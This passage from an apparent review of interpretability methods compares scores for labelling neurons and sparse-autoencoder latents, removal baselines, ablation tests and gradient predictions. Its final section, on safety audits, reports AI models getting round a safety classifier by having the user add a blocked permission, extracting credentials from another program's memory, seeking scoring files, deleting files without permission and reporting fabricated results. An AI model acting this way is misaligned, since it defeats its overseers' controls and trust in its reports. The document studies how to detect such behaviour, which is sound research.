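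Network Dissection labels a neuron by comparing the regions where it is active with the regions people have marked for each concept. When 123 neurons were labelled this way using two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels from each. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a neuron might respond to both things, but the concept from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other.

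Explanations of whole classes changed too. A simple regression explained the "hockey arena" class by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal. TCAV learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet classifiers based on these directions detected the concepts reasonably well in both datasets.

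Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the data distribution are responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images, which alone would change a PMI score considerably. A unit that fires on half of all images with dogs and 1 per cent of the others would have a PMI of 2.9 bits on Pascal and 5.3 bits on ADE20k, with a likelihood ratio of 50 on both. But Network Dissection does not use PMI. The datasets also differ in their images and concept lists (a method cannot choose "ice rink" if the dataset has no such label), and the comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of frequency.

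They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. The experiments on CLIP-Dissect support this advice and are easier to interpret because only the images changed. The neurons (the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet), the 1,000 candidate labels and the correct answers stayed the same.

| Probe dataset | Correct labels |
|---|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden (includes ADE20k and Pascal) | 70.5% |
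| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

Adding the less suitable images did no harm once the suitable ones were present. The test used output neurons with known answers, so the gain could be different for neurons deeper in a network.

Later work has not repeated the swap between ADE20k and Pascal directly. The bootstrap method of *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* resamples a single dataset, so every resample has roughly the same share of dogs and the same kinds of image. A neuron that looks like a horse detector on Pascal could be labelled "horse" in nearly every resample, but this would not test whether the label holds on ADE20k.

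*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) comes closer to a real change of dataset. It tested machine-written labels for SAE latents in the language model Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The study selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Serbian has two alphabets that convert into each other exactly, and the latents missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one.

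Karne chose latents that had already fired on English and Russian, which makes the gap with Serbian look larger, so he treats the size of that gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem, because he used neither to choose the latents. These results matter because the likelihood ratio is robust to prevalence only if the unit fires at the same rate on every sample of the concept. If the concealment unit fired on 40 per cent of English cases but 10 per cent of Serbian ones, and its false-positive rate stayed the same, the ratio would be 222 in English and 56 in Serbian.

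A probe dataset may also lack the inputs a latent responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, on average 15 per cent never fired and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, only about 10 per cent fired fewer than 200 times. The larger SAE had apparently learned more latents specific to particular kinds of data. An analyst cannot calculate a score from the counts for a latent that never fires.

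### Removing a feature

An analyst who removes a feature from an input can fill the gap in three common ways, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls baseline, marginal and conditional removal:

- The baseline method puts in a fixed value, such as zero.
- The marginal method draws values from the dataset without regard to the features still present.
- The conditional method draws values only from cases that match the features still present.

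The choice of baseline distribution matters for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for an output among the features. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The theory behind SHAP, the software that made the method popular in machine learning, uses conditional removal. Because that is hard to compute, the software approximated it with marginal removal.

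Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the theory wrong. Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal, and a model that reads only the first:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

When both features are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide.

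With conditional removal, knowing that feature 2 is 1 implies that feature 1 is 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Feature 2 gets 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25. Feature 1 also gets 0.25. With marginal removal, fixing feature 2 doesn't affect the values drawn for feature 1. The expected output stays at 0.5, so feature 1 gets all the credit.

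Janzing and colleagues justify marginal removal by treating a program's inputs as causes of its output. The analyst wants to know what happens when someone sets one input, which leaves the others unchanged, whereas observing an input also gives information about the values that tend to occur with it. How the features affect one another in the outside world does not matter, because the question is only about the program.

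The usual objection is that marginal removal feeds the model inputs that could never occur. In the example, it tries feature 1 at 1 with feature 2 at 0. This does no harm to a model that ignores feature 2, but consider another:

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The features are always equal, so the bracket is zero and *g* gives the same output as *f* on every real input, but the credits are very different.

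| Removed features filled with | Credit under *f* (features 1 and 2) | Credit under *g* (features 1 and 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed value of 0 | 1 and 0 | 11 and −10 |
| Marginal draws | 0.5 and 0 | 5.5 and −5 |
| Conditional draws | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Marginal removal correctly shows that *g* uses both features, with opposite signs. But the credit of −5 depends entirely on cases that never arise, so it may be of little use to someone who wants to know why the model gave this output for a real case. Conditional removal gives credits of sensible size but cannot distinguish a model that uses feature 2 from one that ignores it.

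*Explaining by Removing* (2020) supports conditional removal by proving that it is the only option if predictions from partial inputs must obey the laws of probability for the data. Janzing and colleagues would reject that requirement, because they want to know what the model does when someone changes its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the question, with marginal removal suited to studying what the model computes and conditional removal to studying what can be learned from the features.

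The choice of baseline also depends on the researcher's question when the features are units in a network. If two latents always fire together but only one affects the next layer, marginal removal gives that one all the credit, while conditional removal divides the credit between them. A researcher needs the marginal result to edit the network, but the conditional result to find which latents carry information about concealment, since either latent provides it.

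Current practice is still divided. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional removal. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal removal, which can exaggerate the importance of correlated features. Software for conditional removal exists, but the second paper found no package that provided confidence intervals with established coverage.

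People may find a less realistic baseline clearer. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several versions with professional analysts, who rated the one that draws every missing feature separately as clearest. Separate draws break even the links among the missing features, so they produce more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal removal.

When features are independent, the marginal and conditional results are equal, but each feature's credit still depends on how common its value is in the baseline. Suppose a model adds two independent features that are each 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If feature 1 is 2 in 90 per cent of the data and feature 2 is 2 in 10 per cent, their credits are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Some researchers regard this as a flaw, but Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable because the more unusual value explains more of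 the departure from the average.

### What to report about the baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. Someone who publishes a concept relevance score owes readers similar details:

- the source and size of the probe dataset, how it differs from the model's training data, and how common the concept is in it
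- what the negatives contain, with a separate firing rate for near misses
- the neurons or descriptions behind any average that serves as the expectation
- for removal methods, what fills the gap and whether it depends on the features that remain

With the concept's frequency and the two firing rates, readers can recalculate the scores for their own setting. If one passage in a hundred conceals information, and the unit still fires at rates of 40 per cent on those passages and 0.18 per cent on the rest, concealment accounts for 69 per cent of its firings. If the other 99 passages are all near misses, that share falls to 2 per cent.

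## Checking scores against known answers and interventions

Nobody knows what the unit in the running example tracks, so nobody can say which of its conflicting scores is right. Researchers can instead test a score on units whose meaning they know. They can also alter a unit and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the concept's name.

### Narrower and broader labels

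Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores that researchers use to judge how well a description fits a unit. They started with units and concepts that match, damaged the concept labels, and checked whether each score fell.

The missing-labels test deletes about half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until about twice as many inputs carry the concept's label, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units in each test. Oikarinen and colleagues used real units from vision and language models, and simulated units that match their concept perfectly and fire on between half of all inputs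 and one in 10,000.

Their list includes weighted PMI but not the likelihood ratio or information gain. The table shows how the same damage affects a wider set of scores, for a unit that fires on 200 of 100,000 passages and matches its concept exactly. Intersection over union is the number of passages where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

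| | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of firings with the concept | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the concept's passages with a firing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| PMI (bits) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | infinite | 999 | infinite |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.0208 | 0.0094 | 0.0168 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
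| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

PMI stays at 9.0 bits when half the labels disappear, because the share of firings with the concept and the concept's overall frequency both halve. The likelihood ratio stays infinite when labels double, because the unit still never fires on a passage without the concept. Information gain falls in both cases, but for a concept found in one passage in 10,000 it would fall by only 0.0008 and 0.0002 bits, respectively.

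Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity (like correlation, but without subtracting the averages), intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of P(concept | unit fires) and P(unit fires | concept). The area under the curve summarises how those two probabilities trade off as we vary the threshold for counting the concept as present.

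In the extra-labels test, P(concept | unit fires) did not fall for any real unit. Human raters usually measure this quantity, which the paper calls "recall" and many others call "precision".

Weighted PMI fell for 96 per cent of real units when labels were missing, but for only 59 per cent when there were extra ones. It passed both tests on the simulated units, so Oikarinen and colleagues call it borderline and blame poor settings, in particular a small weight λ. When weighted PMI is computed from a table of counts, losing half the labels lowers a perfect unit's score by 1 − λ bits, and doubling them lowers it by λ bits. A description that is twice too broad therefore loses only 0.2 bits at MILAN's weight of 0.2, and one that is twice too narrow loses nothing at the full weight of 1. The version in the paper sums a logarithm over the activating inputs, so missing labels lower the score more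 there than in a table of counts.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, fails both tests. In the table above, doubling the labels makes half of them wrong, but accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points because in nearly all passages the concept is absent and the unit doesn't fire.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has the same weakness in the extra-labels test. It is the probability that a random input on which the unit fires has a higher concept value than a random input on which it is silent, with ties counting as half. Doubling the labels lowers a perfect unit's AUC by roughly half the concept's frequency. The drop is about 0.06 for a concept found in a tenth of inputs, but only 0.0005 for one found in a thousandth, which is too small for AUC to pass the test. In the simulations, every score except P(concept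 | unit fires) could detect extra labels when the concept was present in more than 10 per cent of inputs, but latents in sparse autoencoders seldom fire that often.

The sampling method can also make a good score unreliable. Some language-model studies take half their test inputs from those that activate the unit most and the other half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60 per cent of real units in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9 per cent when all inputs were sampled at random. This sampling leaves out most of the passages that don't activate the unit, and those passages show when a description is too broad.

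In the running example, all five passing scores rank concealment first, the surname second and questions last. The correlations are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07, where a perfect match would score 1, so none of the three concepts describes the unit well. This is hard to see from a PMI of 7.6 or 9.0 bits.

### Units with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with a known concept, mostly the output neurons of classifiers, and scored each unit against both correct and incorrect concepts. They measured how consistently a score ranked correct unit-concept pairs above incorrect ones, where a perfect ordering gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.

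| Score | Result |
|---|---:|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Share of the concept's inputs with a firing | 0.80 |
| Weighted PMI | 0.80 |
| Share of firings with the concept | 0.67 |

F1 and intersection over union share a row because they always rank pairs in the same order. The leading scores use the unit's exact activation, and Oikarinen and colleagues think reducing it to a yes or no discards useful information. Weighted PMI is close behind F1. P(unit fires | concept) does equally well despite failing the missing-labels test, so a score that fails that test can still be useful on a particular set of units.

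They chose settings such as the firing threshold separately for each score, using the correct answers for 5 per cent of the units. An analyst studying an unfamiliar unit has no correct answers to choose λ with, so weighted PMI could easily do worse in practice.

Output neurons are also easier cases than most units, because training pushes each one to match a class on the list, whereas a unit deeper in the network may match no short description. The label tests replace a concept with a subset or superset of itself, and a further check with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. But they never replace it with a different concept that tends to occur in the same passages, so they don't cover the mistake of calling a detector of the word "wait" a reasoning latent. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

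Using a passing score takes more work, because the analyst needs labels for inputs on which the unit does not fire. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used one. They suggest that raters could estimate P(concept | unit fires) from the unit's top inputs, and that a generative model could supply new examples of the concept for estimating P(unit fires | concept). The analyst could then combine the two estimates in an F1 score.

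### Removing enriched latents

These tests all concern what makes a unit fire. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether a latent with high enrichment also affects the model's predictions about its concept. It uses four SAEs trained on layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with separate parts of the text for training, finding each latent's concept and running the interventions. Each latent's concept was the next token with the highest enrichment, so a latent that fires just before "York" would have "York" as its concept.

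The paper first checked that its threshold, an enrichment above 4, would reject latents with no meaning. For each SAE it built four null features:

- a random direction in the model's activations
- the direction of a real latent with its coordinates shuffled
- the direction of a real latent with noise added
- the latent that fired least often

The threshold rejected all 16 nulls, but this was an easy test. None of them had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real latents used to make the noisy copies had values between 137 and 187. *Null Controls* concludes that the set of nulls "tests little".

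The ablation test was harder. For each SAE, the paper took the 150 latents with the highest enrichment, subtracted each latent's contribution from the model's activations, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The statistic was

*S* = (Δ*L*_concept − Δ*L*_elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

where Δ*L* is the increase in prediction loss, either at positions where the concept is the next token or at all other positions. A latent counted as supported if *S* exceeded 1.96 and its removal made predictions of the concept worse. A latent whose removal damages all predictions equally would have an *S* near zero.

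Each latent had up to three controls from the same SAE, with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different top concepts. The paper tested them on the original latent's concept. If removing any similarly active latent harmed predictions of "York" as much, the controls would pass too.

The paper compared 405 latents with controls, after excluding latents whose concept was too rare in the last part of the text and four that had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45 per cent of the latents (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 58 per cent) and 0.5 per cent of the controls. The share of supported latents ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across the four SAEs. If the excluded latents with rare concepts are counted as unsupported, the overall share falls to 31 per cent.

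The controls show that the link between a latent and its own concept matters, beyond how active the latent is. They do not show that very high enrichment is better than moderate enrichment, because each control was tested on a concept chosen for a different latent. Among the selected latents, a higher score helped a little. Ablation supported 55 per cent of the ten most enriched latents per SAE and 45 per cent of the top 150. All of these latents came from the top of the list, so the result could be quite different for a latent with an enrichment of 5.

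### When ablation finds no effect

The other 55 per cent of latents might have no specific effect on their concept, or the test might have missed the effect. To find out how much the test misses, *Null Controls* also removed directions that should matter. It used the gradient of the concept token's score, which is the direction in which a small change raises that score fastest.

In the two SAEs on Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 per cent of these gradient directions and supported 40 per cent of the enriched latents and none of the controls. Low sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although gradient directions may have stronger effects than real latents do. The check failed on Pythia-410M. In one layer, removing the gradient direction hurt predictions of the concept less than other predictions in 93 per cent of cases, so the check could not be used to estimate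 the test's sensitivity.

The paper then tested the opposite intervention, adding a latent where it was inactive and checking whether this helped the model predict the concept. Of the 405 latents, 65 per cent passed this activation test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests. But the activation test had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many latents paired with the wrong concept would also have passed.

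Removing a latent and adding to it can give opposite results about whether it affects a feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions, then trained SAEs on it. The network stored some features in pairs, pointing in opposite directions along the same line. The SAEs learned one latent for each such line, and because a latent's activation cannot be negative, it fired for only one feature in the pair. Removing the latent when the other feature was present changed nothing, because its activation was already zero. But pushing it below zero increased that other feature in the output, with little effect on the rest.

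Bal matched latents to features by direction, with cosine similarities as high as 0.9998 for latents that never fired. A count-based score would have missed these matches because the support count would be zero. The example still shows that an ablation can fail for a latent that gives precise control over a feature.

Duplicate latents can hide each other's effects in ablation, as in prediction difference analysis, unless the analyst removes them together. A latent may also affect something other than the next token, such as a choice the model makes several sentences later. An ablation that finds no effect is therefore evidence against only the effect it tested, measured in that way, and the strength of this evidence depends on how often the test detects effects of that kind.

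### Why association does not determine the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no score based on observation can determine what an intervention will do. Let *F* be the function that turns a model's activations into an output, such as the log probability of an answer. The argument has four premises:

1. The score depends only on the activations and outputs that occur on natural prompts.
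2. Those activations vary only in certain directions.
3. The intervention, on average, moves the activations at least partly in some other direction.
4. Nothing known in advance about *F* rules out adding a linear function to it.

We can then add to *F* a linear term that is zero on every natural prompt and varies only in the unexplored direction. Outputs on natural prompts stay the same, so every observational score does too. But the effect of the intervention changes by the amount the term adds, which can be of any size and either sign.

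For an example, take two latents that are always both 0 or both 1, like the features in the Shapley value example, and two possible output functions:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

*G*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁

When the latents *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, *F* and *G* give the same output, 1 or 0. If the latents are equal on every prompt, the two functions therefore produce identical tables of counts, and so the same PMI, information gain and correlation between *x*₁ and the output. More prompts of this kind would not help distinguish *F* from *G*. Setting *x*₁ to 0 on a prompt where both latents are 1 does distinguish them, because the output falls from 1 to 0 under *F* and rises from 1 to 2 under *G*.

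The third premise is the most open to dispute. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations observed within a group could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A large and varied corpus might cover many more, and Guo and colleagues do not claim otherwise. If it covered all of them, the complete data could in principle be used to work out how the output responds to small changes, but a single number such as an enrichment ratio would still not be enough.

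The theorem is also compatible with association and effect being related in real networks, and *Null Controls* found that they often go together. The theorem rules out only a guarantee based on the score alone. An analyst with access to the network can get the missing information by calculating gradients.

### Predictions from probes and gradients

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers. They predicted the effect of removing a latent in two ways. The first used a linear probe, fitted to natural prompts, that related the log probability of the answer to the latent's direction at the last position. The second, the gradient method, multiplied the output's sensitivity to small changes by the change that removing the latent would make. This takes one backward pass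 per prompt.

Where the ablation had some effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last position, so it predicts no effect for a latent that fires only on earlier words. In all the models except Llama, the probe predicted a negligible effect for about 30 to 37 per cent of the selected latents where the gradient predicted a larger one. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

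The probe's effect sizes were also wrong. For steering at the last position, the median effect computed from the gradient was only 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied, and small steering experiments agreed closely with the gradient. One reason is that a latent's activation varies together with many others on natural prompts, so the probe's estimate for that latent includes their effects, while the intervention changes it alone. Another reason is curvature in the relationship between activation and output. If an activation is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the line through the observed points has a slope of 1, but the true slope at both points is 3.

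Gradients can also be inaccurate for large interventions because they describe small changes. In one of the paper's toy examples, an activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is *x*²/4. Setting the activation to zero lowers the average output by 0.5. The probe predicts this correctly because zero already occurs in the data, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 1. In the real models, the gradient's predictions remained useful for steering up to a latent's highest observed activation, but failed for most latents at five times that level.

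The choice of method affects which latents an analyst would pick. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent ranked first by an observational importance score barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. In a broader test on held-out prompts, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficients, for every model and task. The gradient also did better than the observational importance score in three of the four models, but did worse in Gemma-2-2B.

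### Explanations that do not reproduce the output

Some methods go beyond scoring one concept and explain a prediction with a list of concepts and their importance. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper on image models, test whether such a list accounts for the model's output. They calculate a substitute score for each class *i* using only what the explanation contains:

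substitute score for class *i* = Σ (importance of concept *k* for class *i*) × (amount of concept *k* in the image)

They convert these scores into probabilities and compare them with the model's own. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. They also measure the average error in the raw scores, because the probabilities depend mostly on the leading class.

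Kumar and Ahuja first checked their measure on explanations of known quality. An explanation made from the weights of the network's final layer had an error of 0. Replacing its importances with random numbers raised the error to 0.862, and making the concepts random too raised it to 0.883. An older measure gave a perfect result even with random importances, because it does not use them. Another measure matched the model's predicted class for 9 per cent of images with the explanation made from the weights and 98 per cent with the fully random one.

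They then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, on a network trained to recognise objects.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
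| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

The first four methods nearly always pick the same class as the model, but their probabilities differ considerably from the model's. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same error as a random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja think this is partly because most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts have little meaning when the calculation applies them to other images.

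This is a demanding standard. Not all of these methods were designed for users to multiply and add the importances, and a list of concepts could still help someone understand an image. The measure also works only at the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. Within those limits, the result is a good reason not to read a published importance as the amount a concept contributes to the output.

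Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a test of faithfulness because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and, like marginal removal, can create states that never occur naturally. The same objection applies to the ablations in *Null Controls*, although the matched controls partly answer it, because general disruption should also have harmed predictions when the controls were removed. But some explanations can be distinguished only in unnatural states. In the example with *F* and *G*, an explanation based on either function would reproduce every natural output perfectly.

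### Uses for observational scores

Observational scores remain a practical way to find candidates. Once an analyst has recorded the activations and labels, scoring every latent against every concept takes only arithmetic, whereas ablation requires rerunning the model for each latent. *Null Controls* tested 600 of the 4,490 latents that passed the enrichment threshold in its four SAEs. Guo and colleagues also defend using discovery scores to find candidates, and ask for separate evidence only for claims about interventions.

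Gradients weaken the argument about compute, since one backward pass gives estimates for all the latents at once. But the analyst must choose a specific output to measure, which is simple when the answer is "Turkish". It is harder for a concept such as concealing information, because a model can do this in many different words. The analyst must first find a number that represents the behaviour, and if the choice is poor, the gradient would precisely measure the wrong thing.

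Some questions are only about association. Jiang and colleagues searched collections of text for properties that occur together, so what the latents did inside the reader model did not matter. Likewise, someone using a latent as an alarm needs to know how often the concept is present when the latent fires and how many cases the latent misses. The alarm can work well even if removing the latent changes nothing, as long as the association holds on the inputs where people will use it.

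## What the errors mean for claims about safety-relevant concepts

Deception, concealment and dangerous knowledge are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample gives small counts and unstable ratios. Researchers get around this by building test sets that provoke the behaviour, but this makes the concept more common, which changes every score that depends on its frequency. These concepts also tend to appear with distinctive words, so a unit that fires on "secret", "undetected" or the names of pathogens will score well on many test sets even if it responds to nothing else.

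Labels for deception can mix texts about deception with examples of a model deceiving. A spy novel, a court report on fraud and a log in which an assistant hides a failed test from its user all involve concealment, but only the log is evidence of misbehaviour by a model. A score computed from labels that group these texts together cannot distinguish between them.

In the running example, passages with concealment account for 96 per cent of the unit's firings in a test set where a tenth of the passages involve it, but only 10 per cent in the original corpus. In a corpus where one passage in 10,000 involves concealment, the share is 2 per cent.

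### "This unit represents deception"

Some of the most careful evidence for a claim of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of further training a model on bad answers in one narrow field. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team looked for the latents behind this spread of bad behaviour.

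Researchers ran 44 prompts through the original model and nine retrained versions of it, then ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by how much their average activation rose after retraining. The prompts were the same before and after, so their wording could not explain a rise. The score was the difference in activation rather than the ratio, so a latent could not rank at the top just because its original activation was tiny. Although 44 prompts is a small sample, a single retrained model was enough to find the most relevant latents.

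The team then tested the top 1,000 latents by steering, or adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations at every token. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that most increased malicious answers in the original model and reduced them in the retrained models. The most influential was the "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

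Wang and colleagues number each latent by its rank on the selection score, which only loosely predicted the effect of steering. None of the nine highest-ranked latents made the final list of ten. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth, and the other nine on the list ranked between 31st and 573rd. If the team had steered only the top 100, they would have found four of the ten.

The names also need care, because "misalignment" describes what the ten latents do as a group better than what any one of them represents. Six of the ten relate to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors.

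Wang and colleagues drew on an earlier audit at Anthropic, in which investigators searched a model for a hidden objective. They acknowledge that their task was easier because they already knew the bad behaviour, could trigger it at will and could compare the model before and after brief training.

Anthropic used latents more widely in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in the model's system card (its report on testing the model) in April 2026. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task), and the team used these pairs to choose latents. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set.

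Such a rule flags about one in a hundred transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whatever they contain. If one transcript in 2,000 involved deception and the rule flagged every case, only about 5 per cent of the flags would be correct. A latent is also more likely to reach a high value somewhere in a long transcript, so the rule will flag long transcripts more often unless the calibration set has similar lengths.

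To filter out false alarms, Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline removed those in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most concerning clusters. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files that would reveal how its task was scored. In another, a latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when the model emptied some files instead of deleting them. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug, and emptying the files was a valid solution. Both labels sound alarming, but the second case is much more ambiguous.

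The steering experiments produced effects that could not have been predicted from a table of counts. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired during the attempt. Amplifying the latent strongly suppressed the search for credentials because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe, even though the firing might suggest that the latent drove the search. Reducing the latent also suppressed the search, because the model then used ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

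In another experiment, association and effect matched. Directions for positive emotions such as calm were more active just before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and amplifying these directions made those actions more frequent. But Anthropic struggled to find a clear correlation between how much a latent's activation changed over the model's main post-training and the effect of steering it. Wang and colleagues had success selecting latents by a similar measure, though they had warned that longer and broader training might be harder to audit.

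Even a well-named latent may not support a claim about what the model believes. In one case, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permission setting, and the model planned to have the user add it instead. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, which turns activations into short descriptions, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the circumvention itself rather than a belief that it was wrong.

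A summary can lose the distinction between a model's activations carrying information about something and the model being aware of it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as indicating that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". An active latent supports a weaker claim, that the model's activations carry information about the transgression. A stronger test would check that the signal is absent when the same action is permitted, and that changing the signal alters what the model does.

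By September Anthropic was also using written readouts of activations. A Claude-based investigator compared such readouts with what the model had said for the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In one session the model had no way to run code but reported a result from "my runs", and the readout at that point described an invented experiment. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. Using flagged transcripts is a sensible way to find examples, but it does not show how often a readout would mention fabrication when a model reports a real experiment. People reviewed the findings, but the analysis included no steering test.

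In the April audit, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was in a test in 7.6 per cent of turns in simulated audits, but in only 7 of about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions. The rate was nearly 30 times higher in the simulated audits, but coding sessions are an easy baseline. Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which are easier to mistake for tests. A probe built from pairs of prompts for the same concept correlated only weakly with the readouts.

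To claim that a unit represents deception, a team therefore needs to compare how often the unit fires when a model deceives with how often it fires when a model handles the same subject honestly. Claiming that the unit also causes deception requires an intervention with matched controls, because in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported a causal role for only 45 per cent of highly enriched latents.

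### "No unit represents it"

Suppose an analyst checks a different latent against the 50 passages that conceal information and finds that it never fires. If its true firing rate on such passages is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.058. The result is therefore consistent with a firing rate of up to about 6 per cent, which is nearly 30 times the base rate if the latent fires on 0.2 per cent of all passages.

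The table shows how much text the analyst would need to lower this limit, at 95 per cent confidence, if concealment stays at one passage in 2,000.

| Passages in the corpus | Cases of concealment, none with a firing | Highest firing rate still possible | Multiple of base rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 50 | 5.8% | 29 |
| 600,000 | 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1,500,000 | 750 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 |

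The first 50 cases are strong evidence against a general detector, because a latent that fires on half of all concealment would miss all 50 in only about one in 10¹⁵ samples. But a latent for one kind of concealment could easily be missed. If one case in 20 involves an assistant hiding its own mistake, a perfect detector of that behaviour would still fire on none of the 50 cases in about 8 per cent of samples, and that detector may be the latent that matters most to a safety team.

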